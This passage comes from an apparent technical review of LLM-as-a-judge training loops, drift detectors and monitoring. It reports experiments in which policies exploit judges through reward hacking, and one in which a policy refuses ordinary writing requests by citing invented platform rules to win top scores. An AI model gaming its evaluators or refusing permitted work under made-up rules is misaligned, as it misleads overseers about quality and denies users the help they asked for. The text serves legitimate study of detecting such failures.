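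The correction becomes unstable when the two terms in its denominator are close, as they are in the exploited loop above, where developers most need the correction. The denominator there is 0.04, so an error of 0.01 in the pass rate changes the estimate of q by 0.25. In the honest loop, the same error changes it by about 0.015.

A judge's error rates also depend on the policy it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether calibration on one model's answers carries over to another's. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a TPR minus FPR of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same calibration for two models produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order of accuracy.

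Unlike those two models, a policy in an agent-judge loop has trained against the judge. Its training rewards the answers that raise the FPR, so a calibration set from the start of training soon goes out of date. In Zhou's experiment, the judge initially accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. Putting these rates and the final pass rate of 0.938 into the formula gives an accuracy of 92%. The true accuracy was about 20%, so correcting the pass rate with the old labels would have misled a team almost as badly as not correcting it.

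### Invisible changes and absent ones

A well-known result about drift resembles the identification problem. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two pure forms of drift. In *virtual drift*, only the distribution of the data a monitor can see changes, while in *real drift*, only the relation between that data and the true labels changes. A monitor without labels can't detect real drift unless virtual drift accompanies it.

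Whether such a monitor raises an alarm depends only on x, so if x has the same distribution before and after the change, the probability of an alarm is also the same. More generally, Sanderink (2026) states in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* that the change can't raise the probability of an alarm by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of x. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

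Sanderink checked the result with an image classifier by combining its uncertainty over 10,000 images into one measure. The measure separated corrupted images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.955, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. Solozobov (2026) ran a similar check in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, using 1.37 million loans from 11 years of lending. When only the relation between the borrowers' features and their outcomes changed, the readings of four label-free monitors didn't change at all in any period. Both null results were inevitable, because a monitor that doesn't use the labels can't respond to a change in them. They are checks on a theorem and don't measure how often real drift occurs.

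Applying the theorem to an agent-judge loop requires deciding what x is. For a detector that monitors the scores, x is the score. In the earlier example, the scores had the same distribution in weeks 1 and 6, but far fewer of the accepted answers were correct in week 6. This was real drift, so the detector could not detect it. For a detector that monitors the answers themselves, the same event is virtual drift. Whether a given solution to a given maths problem is correct doesn't change from week to week, so the tutor must have been giving different answers, and the detector could pick up that change.

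At an exploited fixed point, the answers and their relation to quality both stay the same, so there is no change to detect.

If the team had people check a sample of the tutor's accepted answers every week, a drift detector on their labels would catch the fall between weeks 1 and 6, when the share of accepted answers that were correct dropped from 96% to 32%. At the exploited fixed point, that share would stay at about 20% from week to week, so the same detector would raise no alarm, even though anyone who read the figure would see the problem at once.

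### What silence does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much silence should change anyone's mind. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, and

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that its settled loop is exploited and an 80% chance that it is honest. Each month, its detector has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when scores are stationary. Scores are stationary in both cases, so the chance of a month without an alarm is 0.95 whether the loop is exploited or honest. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so a month without an alarm leaves the chance of exploitation at 20%.

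If the monthly false alarms are independent, a year without an alarm has a probability of 0.95¹², or about 54%, under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is still 1. A quiet year is therefore no reason for a team to feel more confident.

Silence can even make an exploited equilibrium more likely. Suppose the team also considers a third possibility, that quality is falling in a way that shows in the scores, and that the detector would stay silent in that case only 10% of the time:

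| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of silence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled and honest | 60% | 0.95 | 73% |
| Settled and exploited | 20% | 0.95 | 24% |
| Visibly getting worse | 20% | 0.10 | 3% |

A flat score stream nearly rules out the third hypothesis. Most of that hypothesis's probability shifts to the other two, an honest loop and an exploited equilibrium, in proportion to their prior probabilities. The chance that something is wrong falls from 40% to 27%, but the chance of an exploited equilibrium rises from 20% to 24%. An honest loop is still three times as likely as an exploited one.

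A flat score stream can hide many defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's deployed agent for ordering food and drinks, which had an automated gate meant to flag failed conversations. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as a cart with the wrong items. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't recover the true defect rate from a gate that never flags anything.

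In a set of 220 conversations, this system's judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use the judge's notes or scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a hard-coded rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. A pass was therefore good evidence that the agent was running, but no evidence about the quality of its orders, because a pass was equally probable whether the orders were right or wrong. This was one product from one company, and the fault came from how the gate was set up rather than from a feedback loop, but the same reasoning applies to a flat score stream.

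### Would a detector running from the start have caught it?

One reply is that the detector should have been running from the start of training, when it could have caught the rise in the tutor's pass rate.

But honest improvement sets off the same alarm, so its weight as evidence depends on how often it goes off in each kind of run. If it goes off in 95% of runs that end up exploited and 90% of runs that end up honest, its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. An alarm then raises the chance of exploitation from 20% to 21%.

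Scores that stayed flat throughout the run would be more informative. Their likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.10, which cuts the chance of exploitation to 11%. The chance doesn't fall to zero because a policy can swap accepted right answers for accepted wrong ones without raising the pass rate. But with these numbers only 9% of runs stay flat throughout, mostly because training achieved little, and a run whose scores climbed to 0.94 isn't one of them.

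The size of the rise can be more informative than the alarm. If the judge's error rates stay constant, an increase in accuracy, q, raises the pass rate by that increase multiplied by TPR − FPR. This difference was 0.31 at the start of Zhou's experiment, so with constant error rates, accuracy would have had to rise from 21% to 92% to take the pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94. Anyone who found that increase implausible after a few rounds of self-play would have had good reason to suspect the judge.

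Zhou also ran a control that rewarded agreement with the answer key instead of the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the judge's pass rate stayed statistically flat. In the comparable run that rewarded the judge's approval, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. In that setting, real accuracy gains would hardly have triggered an alarm based on the pass rate, and a large rise in the pass rate was strong evidence of exploitation. A detector with access only to the judge's scores could not draw that conclusion, because doing so requires either labels from the start of training or a control run with a trustworthy reward.

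### What silence does rule out

If the detector raises no alarm, that is evidence against any event that would probably have triggered one. For example, an unannounced new version of the judge that is noticeably stricter or more lenient would make the pass rate change abruptly, so the absence of an alarm makes such an update unlikely. It is also evidence against an ongoing collapse in which the tutor produces gibberish or empty answers, provided the judge rejects them.

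A flat score stream rules out a harmful shift in the prompts only if the judge can still tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a school signs up whose pupils ask harder questions, and the share of correct answers falls by 20 percentage points. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the pass rate of the honest loop in the first table falls by 0.20 × 0.68, or almost 14 points, which any of the usual detectors would find. In the exploited loop it falls by only 0.20 × 0.04, or less than 1 point, because the judge accepts nearly everything.

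A quiet detector is most informative when the team already knows that quality was good and is worried only that it may have changed. Suppose the company has turned off training and frozen the judge, and people checked a random sample of answers in January. They found that 94% were correct and that the judge had the honest loop's error rates. By March, the company thinks there is a 20% chance that new users have brought the harder questions. The detector would have stayed quiet 1% of the time with such a shift and 95% of the time without one. Its silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.95, which lowers the chance of a shift from 20% to about 0.3%.

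The detector and its false-alarm rate are the same as in the earlier calculation, where the absence of an alarm left a 20% chance unchanged. In March, the team has human labels from January that establish the level of quality, and the absence of an alarm is evidence that quality is still at that level. If the January labels had shown that 20% of the tutor's answers were correct, the absence of an alarm would have been evidence that its quality was still that low.

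### When real outcomes mislead too

These problems can persist even when the monitor uses real outcomes instead of a judge's opinion. Hospitals, for example, use *outcome prediction models* to help decide whom to treat, and they later find out what happened to each patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model can harm patients while its predictive performance stays the same or improves.

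In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they are predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help.

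The paper doesn't give survival rates for this example, but invented ones show the effect. Half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without.

| | Before: treat everyone | After: treat slow-growing tumours only |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
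| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Survival overall | 60% | 50% |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC (the same measure as the AUROC above) is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. For a model with only two possible predictions, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. Before deployment, 58% of survivors have slow-growing tumours and 63% of those who die have fast-growing ones, which gives an AUC of 0.60. After deployment, both figures are 70%, which gives 0.70. The model discriminates better because withholding treatment makes the patients it ranked lower do worse. A team that monitored only the AUC would report an improvement, even though 100 more of every 1,000 patients die within six months.

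The theorem covers a simple setting in which the feature, the treatment and the outcome each take two values. The hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and now treats only one of the two patient groups, the one whose predicted outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment harms neither group, the AUC can't fall after deployment. Even then, deployment harms patients if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefited from it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated a range of treatment effects and found harmful cases without extreme assumptions. In some of them, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

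A rising AUC can also be good news. If the hospital had previously treated no one, and the treatment helped the patients with better prospects, treating them would widen the survival gap between them and the other patients and raise the AUC. Interpreting the rise requires knowing what the hospital did before. A falling AUC is equally ambiguous, and a team that relied on it could withdraw a model that was saving lives.

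### Calibration before and after

*Calibration* seems to do better. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of survival, 70% survive. In the example, the model still gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival after deployment, but only 30% of them survive, so a calibration check would show that something had changed.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no group's outcomes. If the prediction f(x) for group x equals the survival rate under both the old and new treatment policies, those two rates must be equal. The difference between them is the change in treatment multiplied by the treatment's effect, so for every group either the treatment stayed the same or it had no effect. The model therefore brought no benefit through the treatment decisions it was supposed to improve.

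Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a single deployment without retraining, but their example can be extended. A model retrained on the new data predicts 70% and 30%. With a threshold of, say, 60%, the hospital treats the same patients as before, and the same proportions survive. The retrained model is therefore perfectly calibrated and performatively stable, and it will pass every later calibration check. The harm that began with the first deployment continues, and the calibration shows only that replacing the first model with the second changed nothing.

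The records may also stop containing the evidence that would correct the rule. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If ECMO later improved enough to help some of these patients, nobody would notice, because none of them would receive it. Similarly, when a policy has stopped producing good answers, the training data the judge gets from it lacks examples of them.

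The hospital in the radiotherapy example could still have found the harm by checking survival, which fell from 60% to 50%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other changes over the same period can distort such before-and-after comparisons. They recommend a randomised trial in which some caregivers have access to the model and others don't, with patients' outcomes as the measure of success.

### Choosing what to monitor

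When people act on a model's prediction, they can change the outcome and make a correct prediction look wrong. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can book a follow-up appointment for patients at high risk. If 40 of every 100 patients the model flags would return without follow-up, and follow-up prevents half of these returns, only 20 come back. The model's *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged patients who return, then appears to be 20% instead of 40%, and more effective follow-up would lower it further.

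Monitoring only patients who had no follow-up avoids this effect but can cause false alarms if the selection is ignored. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Machine Learning-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Performativity*, point out that untreated patients are disproportionately those with a low predicted risk. They show that monitoring can still be valid if it uses performance measures that account for patients' characteristics and makes an assumption about how doctors choose treatments, for instance that patients with the same recorded information differ only by chance in whether they get treated. An earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), adds that this approach works best when treatment doesn't hide the areas where the model has deteriorated most.

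The 2023 paper argues that a team should first specify what it wants to know, in terms of what would happen to patients under a given treatment, and only then choose a statistic. It compares three standards:

- The model's average predictive values stay above fixed thresholds.
- They stay above thresholds in each of several chosen subgroups.
- The predicted risks are not overconfident by more than a set tolerance for any kind of patient.

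For each standard, the team can use ordinary records or assign treatments at random with known probabilities. Random assignment lets the team correct for selection by weighting. A patient who had a one-in-four chance of getting no follow-up, and got none, counts four times.

Feng and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of deterioration, each starting at the 500th patient. They set the monitors that adjust for treatment to give false alarms in at most 10% of runs of 4,000 patients. A naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when the deterioration affected everyone, but among the slowest in some other settings. Of the monitors that adjusted for treatment, the one that checked for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful. Randomisation sped up detection only when the deterioration concerned the treatment that doctors rarely chose, and slowed it when the deterioration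 concerned the usual treatment. These are simulations of one medical problem, so the ranking may not carry over to other systems.

The form of the three standards does carry over. Each compares performance with a fixed requirement, not with the model's own past. Feng and colleagues caution that an alarm under the overconfidence standard may mean the model has deteriorated or that it was poorly calibrated from the start. This ambiguity would be a defect in a drift detector, but it is useful for a settled loop because an alarm can go off even though nothing is changing. The tutor's equivalent would be a requirement that at least 90% of the answers the judge accepts are correct. The actual figures for the two loops in the first table are 98% and 21%, so the exploited loop would fail whenever someone checked it with enough labels.

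Hospitals learn about readmissions within a month, but somebody has to label the tutor's answers, and the choice of which answers to label can also mislead. Feng and colleagues mention *verification bias*, an old problem with diagnostic tests in which the test result affects whether a patient gets the biopsy that would confirm it. A company has the same problem if its staff review only the answers that the judge rejects. They would find that 69% of the rejected answers were wrong in the honest loop and 90% in the exploited loop, so they would conclude that the exploited loop had the better judge. They would never see the 744 wrong answers in every 1,000 that this judge accepted.

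## What have experiments found when scores level off?

To record an exploited equilibrium, an experiment would have to follow a judge's scores until they stop rising, measure true quality another way, and check that the policy has also stopped changing. Each published study does part of this, and Zhou's, the source of the tutor's pass rate of 0.94, comes closest.

### A pass rate that holds near 0.9

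Zhou trained Qwen3 models by self-play on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then graded them without a reference answer. If it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two became a training pair, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) shifted the model toward the accepted one. Zhou measured accuracy by comparing the final answers with a key hidden from both the policy and the judge.

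In the main run, a 4-billion-parameter model went through two training iterations. Its pass rate on all 1,319 test questions, averaged over three random seeds, rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while its accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. Even before training, at least 71% of the passed answers were wrong, and afterwards at least 78% were.

Training made the policy's wrong answers more convincing. On a subset of 128 questions, a judge with the original parameters accepted 89% of the policy's wrong answers after training, up from 65% before. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than the earlier ones and cleanly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. Training may also have made the judge more lenient, since the judge and the policy started as the same model.

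The main run compares the policy at only two points, so it shows a rise but can't show a plateau. Zhou also ran five iterations with three seeds. In those runs, the pass rate climbed to about 0.9 and stayed there, while accuracy changed by 0.024 ± 0.035. This is the clearest published example of a judge's scores leveling off when most passes are errors.

The plateau is in the pass rate, measured on 128 questions. At a pass rate of 0.9, the standard error for one seed is about 0.027, so a slow further rise could look flat. The policy may also have kept changing while the pass rate stayed level.

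This loop can slow down because of how it makes training pairs. A question produces a pair only if its four answers get different verdicts. At a pass rate of 0.72, at most about 94 of the 128 questions produce a pair on average, and at 0.9, at most about 44 do. As the judge accepts more answers, the loop produces fewer pairs, whether or not the accepted answers are right.

### Other judges accept the same answers

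A team that distrusted its judge might ask a different one. Zhou had several other models grade the same answers before and after self-play:

| Judge | FPR before | FPR after | TPR − FPR before | TPR − FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
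| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Llama, Gemma and the larger Qwen model all became worse at distinguishing the policy's right answers from its wrong ones, even though the policy never trained against them. The figures come from the seed with the smallest effect on the panel. Averaged over three seeds, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after self-play.

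If the three judges had made independent mistakes, they would have unanimously accepted about 497 of the wrong answers in that seed, but they accepted 581. Zhou explains the excess by assuming that every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If training makes wrong answers more plausible, each judge becomes more likely to accept them, and no voting rule that counts an extra acceptance in an answer's favour can undo this.

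Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward made matters worse. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence of quality when a policy has trained against any similar judge.

### A judge that has to answer first

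Zhou then changed how the judge reached its verdict. Telling the judge to solve the problem before scoring, and to reject if uncertain, left the false positive rate at 0.719. The rate fell to 0.012 when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, which it could still see. Having the judge solve the problem without seeing the candidate, and accepting the candidate only if the two answers matched, worked about as well and still accepted 97% of correct answers.

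If a judge solves each problem independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the policy. Its FPR therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This judge solved 93% of them, so its FPR should have been at most 0.07. With the recompute prompt, the FPR was ten times that, so the candidate must have influenced the judge's own solution.

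Zhou also used the blind-solving judge as the reward. Over two iterations and three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the new reward prevented the false rise in scores but didn't make the policy better at maths.

The method, in which the judge first writes its own solution, needs a judge that can solve the task and answers that can be compared exactly. Zhou tested it on programming problems without any training, by picking the program that the judge rated highest out of 16. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, writing a solution first cut the gap between the judge's scores and the truth from 0.38 to 0.23. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

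### Where the gap was small

The same 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 20% as a policy and 93% as a problem-solving judge because Zhou deliberately handicapped the policy, making it reply in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. This kept the policy's accuracy low enough to reveal a gap between pass rate and accuracy, since that gap can't exceed one minus accuracy.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
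|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reasoning suppressed, 4B | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| GSM8K, reasoning suppressed, 8B | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Maths with step-by-step reasoning, 4B | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| TruthfulQA, factual questions, 4B | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

On TruthfulQA, the judge was slightly too strict, and self-play did not lead to exploitation. When a policy is already right most of the time, its judge can accept half of its mistakes, as the judge with step-by-step reasoning did (its FPR was 0.54), but there are few mistakes to accept. The danger is greatest for tasks at the edge of what the policy can do, which are also the tasks developers most want it to improve on.

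Self-play doesn't always lead to exploitation, even from the same starting point. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five seeds, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, it ended at 0.60 and 0.64. Zhou treats these two as clean controls because training had not inflated their scores. But their accuracy was only 23% and 24%, so more than 60% of their passes were errors too. Because the pass rate stayed roughly flat in both runs, a detector would have found little, even though the judge was unreliable from the start.

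The control described earlier also used DPO but rewarded agreement with the answer key, and its pass rate stayed flat, so the inflation came from the judge's reward rather than from DPO itself. A single author did all of this work, mostly on grade-school maths, and the largest gaps occur under an artificial restriction. The experiments show that a judge's scores can level off high while accuracy stays low, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

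### Perfect scores for refusing to answer

Liu and colleagues studied tasks that have no answer key, such as essays and advice. They trained their judges on the verdicts of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. After policy training, they used the same model as a "gold" judge, in place of an answer key, to score the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

Experiments have compared judges that give a score immediately with judges that reason first. Most policies trained against a judge that scored immediately eventually earned its maximum score of 9. Their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

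Policies trained against reasoning judges also came close to 9, and their gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. These results met the experiment's own standard for success, and the team then read the outputs.

In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it to write text. It then added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal and an invented rule banning this exact request. The team found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected from this policy. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to counter the strategy, but the strategy still worked.

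GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, did the same. Arena-Hard is a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. A policy trained against a judge that compared responses in pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, also by misleading GPT-4.1.

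Testing the judges in advance would not have revealed which kind of failure to expect. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low by the end |
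| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High by the end |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High by the end |

Training against the judge with the lowest agreement led to high gold scores, while training against the one with the highest agreement led to low ones. A fixed set of responses tests the judge on what other models have written, whereas training pushes the policy toward responses that the judge gets wrong.

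The scores level off here mainly because 9 is the top of the scale, so this plateau alone doesn't establish a fixed point. The experiment adds to the self-play results by showing the outside check fail. A stronger judge and a second judge on a well-known benchmark both rated the policy favorably, even though it was refusing to do what people asked. Both judges were OpenAI models, so they may share some weaknesses.

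### When quality levels off and the reward doesn't

Sometimes the judge's score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge credited. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% of both.

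A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy every 25 steps without affecting its training. With the weak judge, the reward rose until the end of training or nearly so, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. That policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the reward and the panel's scores rose together, and the HealthBench score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

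To see what training was teaching the policy, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. Their *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, then stayed near those levels. Exploitation continues during the plateau, since at a steady rate of 65% the panel unanimously rejects 65 of every 100 equally weighted criteria that the judge newly credits. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

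In about a third of 53,447 errors, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, such as giving a drug's dose but not its side effects. In another third, it gave credit for something the response only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

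The weak judge's scores rise here rather than level off. A drift detector on the reward would keep finding change, while one on the panel's scores would eventually stop finding it, and neither would show whether the policy was good.

### A rubric that leaves things out

The strong judge applied the rubrics well, but training against it made the responses worse according to other evaluators judging without the rubric. For the medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the final policy with the untrained model, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

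When the panel scored individual qualities from 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics explain part of this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% depended on avoiding faults. Responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The team says this evidence is correlational, but it fits Wang and Huang's account, in which effort moves away from whatever the evaluation ignores.

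Since frontier models are expensive to consult at every checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric C into the policy's instructions, sample ten responses o to each prompt x, and compute how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is the average over responses of

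(log π(o|x) − log π(o|x, C)) / (number of tokens in o)

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much the same text without the rubric as it would with it.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and reached its best value within 100 steps of when they did. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while the reward was still rising, so the team could have used it to decide when to stop.

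However, the gap can't detect faults that the rubric omits. In the strong-judge runs, it kept moving toward zero until the last checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap and the panel's scores both depend on the rubric, so they can agree while missing the same faults. The comparison also uses one training run per setting, and all its evaluators are language models.

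### Loops that settle without training

A loop can settle even when no parameters change. In many products, a model repeatedly revises its own output, and this reaches a fixed point when a revision returns the same text. Quality got worse in one study of such loops and apparently improved in another.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a Gemini model convert images of tables into HTML. The same model scored each version from 0 to 100 and listed the errors it found, which the next version had to address. Each table went through eight versions. Kim measured true quality with TEDS, which rates from 0 to 1 how closely a table's structure and text match those of the correct table.

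On 476 financial tables, the average TEDS fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last, with 44% of the drop in the first revision. Yet the model returned the table unchanged in 54% of revisions. In a control run, Kim removed the judge's comments and told the model only to improve its previous version. The share of unchanged revisions rose to 84%, but on the 99 tables that completed both runs, quality fell by the same amount.

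The judge's scores were also little help in choosing among the versions. When two versions of a table differed, the judge gave them the same score in 37 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Using the right answers to pick the best of the eight versions could have gained 0.019, but picking the one with the highest judge score lost between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on how ties were broken.

On 272 tables from a more varied collection, average quality changed by only 0.002, but 26% of tables got worse and 21% got better. Some of the losses on both datasets may matter little to a reader, because TEDS also penalises tables that depart from a dataset's conventions, such as its layout for section labels. Kim's results show that many individual outputs stayed the same, not that a judge's scores levelled off.

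Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the happier case in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*. They asked GPT-5.5 to revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. With the sampling temperature at 0, every abstract reached a point where a revision changed nothing, after 2.6 revisions on average. Some later changed again, so only 92% of the final revisions left the text untouched. The average edit shrank from 5.9% of the text to 0.03%.

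Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had no part in the revisions, then compared the original, the first revision and the last revision of ten of the abstracts. It picked the last revision every time. Its average ratings rose from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 5 for clarity and from 3.5 to 5.0 for scientific style, while technical fidelity stayed at 5.0.

### What differs between the two revision loops?

Convergence can't explain the difference, since most outputs converged in both loops. The judge's feedback can't explain it either, because Kim's tables lost just as much quality without that feedback.

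The instructions are one plausible cause. Wu and colleagues told the model to preserve every claim, method, result and number, whereas the model in Kim's main loop was free to rewrite the whole table. When Kim told it to keep the existing structure, severe losses became rarer, significantly so on the financial tables, but the result was still no better than the first version. The tasks matter too, because an abstract from a published paper already has the right content, so a cautious editor can improve its style with little risk. A table that is mostly correct has little room to improve, and a single misplaced row can outweigh several small corrections.

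The studies also measured quality differently. Kim compared the tables with known answers, but Wu and colleagues relied on one language model's judgments of ten abstracts, with no human check. Outside judges also approved of the wrong answers in Zhou's study and the refusals in Liu's. There is still reason to trust this judge more, because the abstract loop never rewarded or selected a version for its score and so created no pressure to exploit a judge's errors. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini may rate the same style of prose highly, and ten comparisons can't rule that out.

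The results fit the conclusion that a revision loop settles on text that suits its model's preferences, and that the quality of this text depends on how well those preferences match the purpose of the task.

### No direct test of a drift detector

No published experiment appears to have run CUSUM, ADWIN or a similar detector on a judge's scores until training converged. The claim that such a detector stops raising alarms at an exploited equilibrium is therefore based on the definition of a stationary stream and on related experiments, such as Gower-Winter's on artificial data.

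The closest experiment is about detecting when hacking begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes training runs with a known flaw in the reward. A policy earned its ordinary judge score plus a bonus of up to 0.5 whenever its response had a planted feature, such as self-praise. Hacking began in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478.

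The team then gave several monitoring systems the training logs without revealing the bonus. The best was a language-model agent that could compare early and late outputs, run calculations and narrow down when hacking began. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average over the six runs with hacking. Simpler monitors that read three examples at each of 16 steps found hacking in only three of those runs, and showing them the scores did not make their estimates of when it began more accurate. The agent relied on comparing later outputs with those from before the hacking began, which would be impossible with a log that started after the policy had settled.

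Averages can also hide rises and falls on individual prompts. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tracked individual prompts between checkpoints of small, GPT-2-scale policies and counted a case as reward hacking when the learned reward rose and an outside judge's score fell. In 3 of 12 settings, some prompts showed this pattern but the checkpoint averages did not.

Much of this may be noise. In the most aggressive setting, the reward and the judge's score both moved in 120 cases. Both rose in 26, both fell in 27, only the reward rose in 37, and only the judge's score rose in 30. If the two scores moved up and down at random, each count would be about 30, and a split like this could easily occur by chance. Abahana also labels prompts on which neither score moves "conservative stagnation". The label covers both good responses that stay good and bad ones that stay bad, so, like a drift detector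 that raises no alarm, it doesn't distinguish between them.

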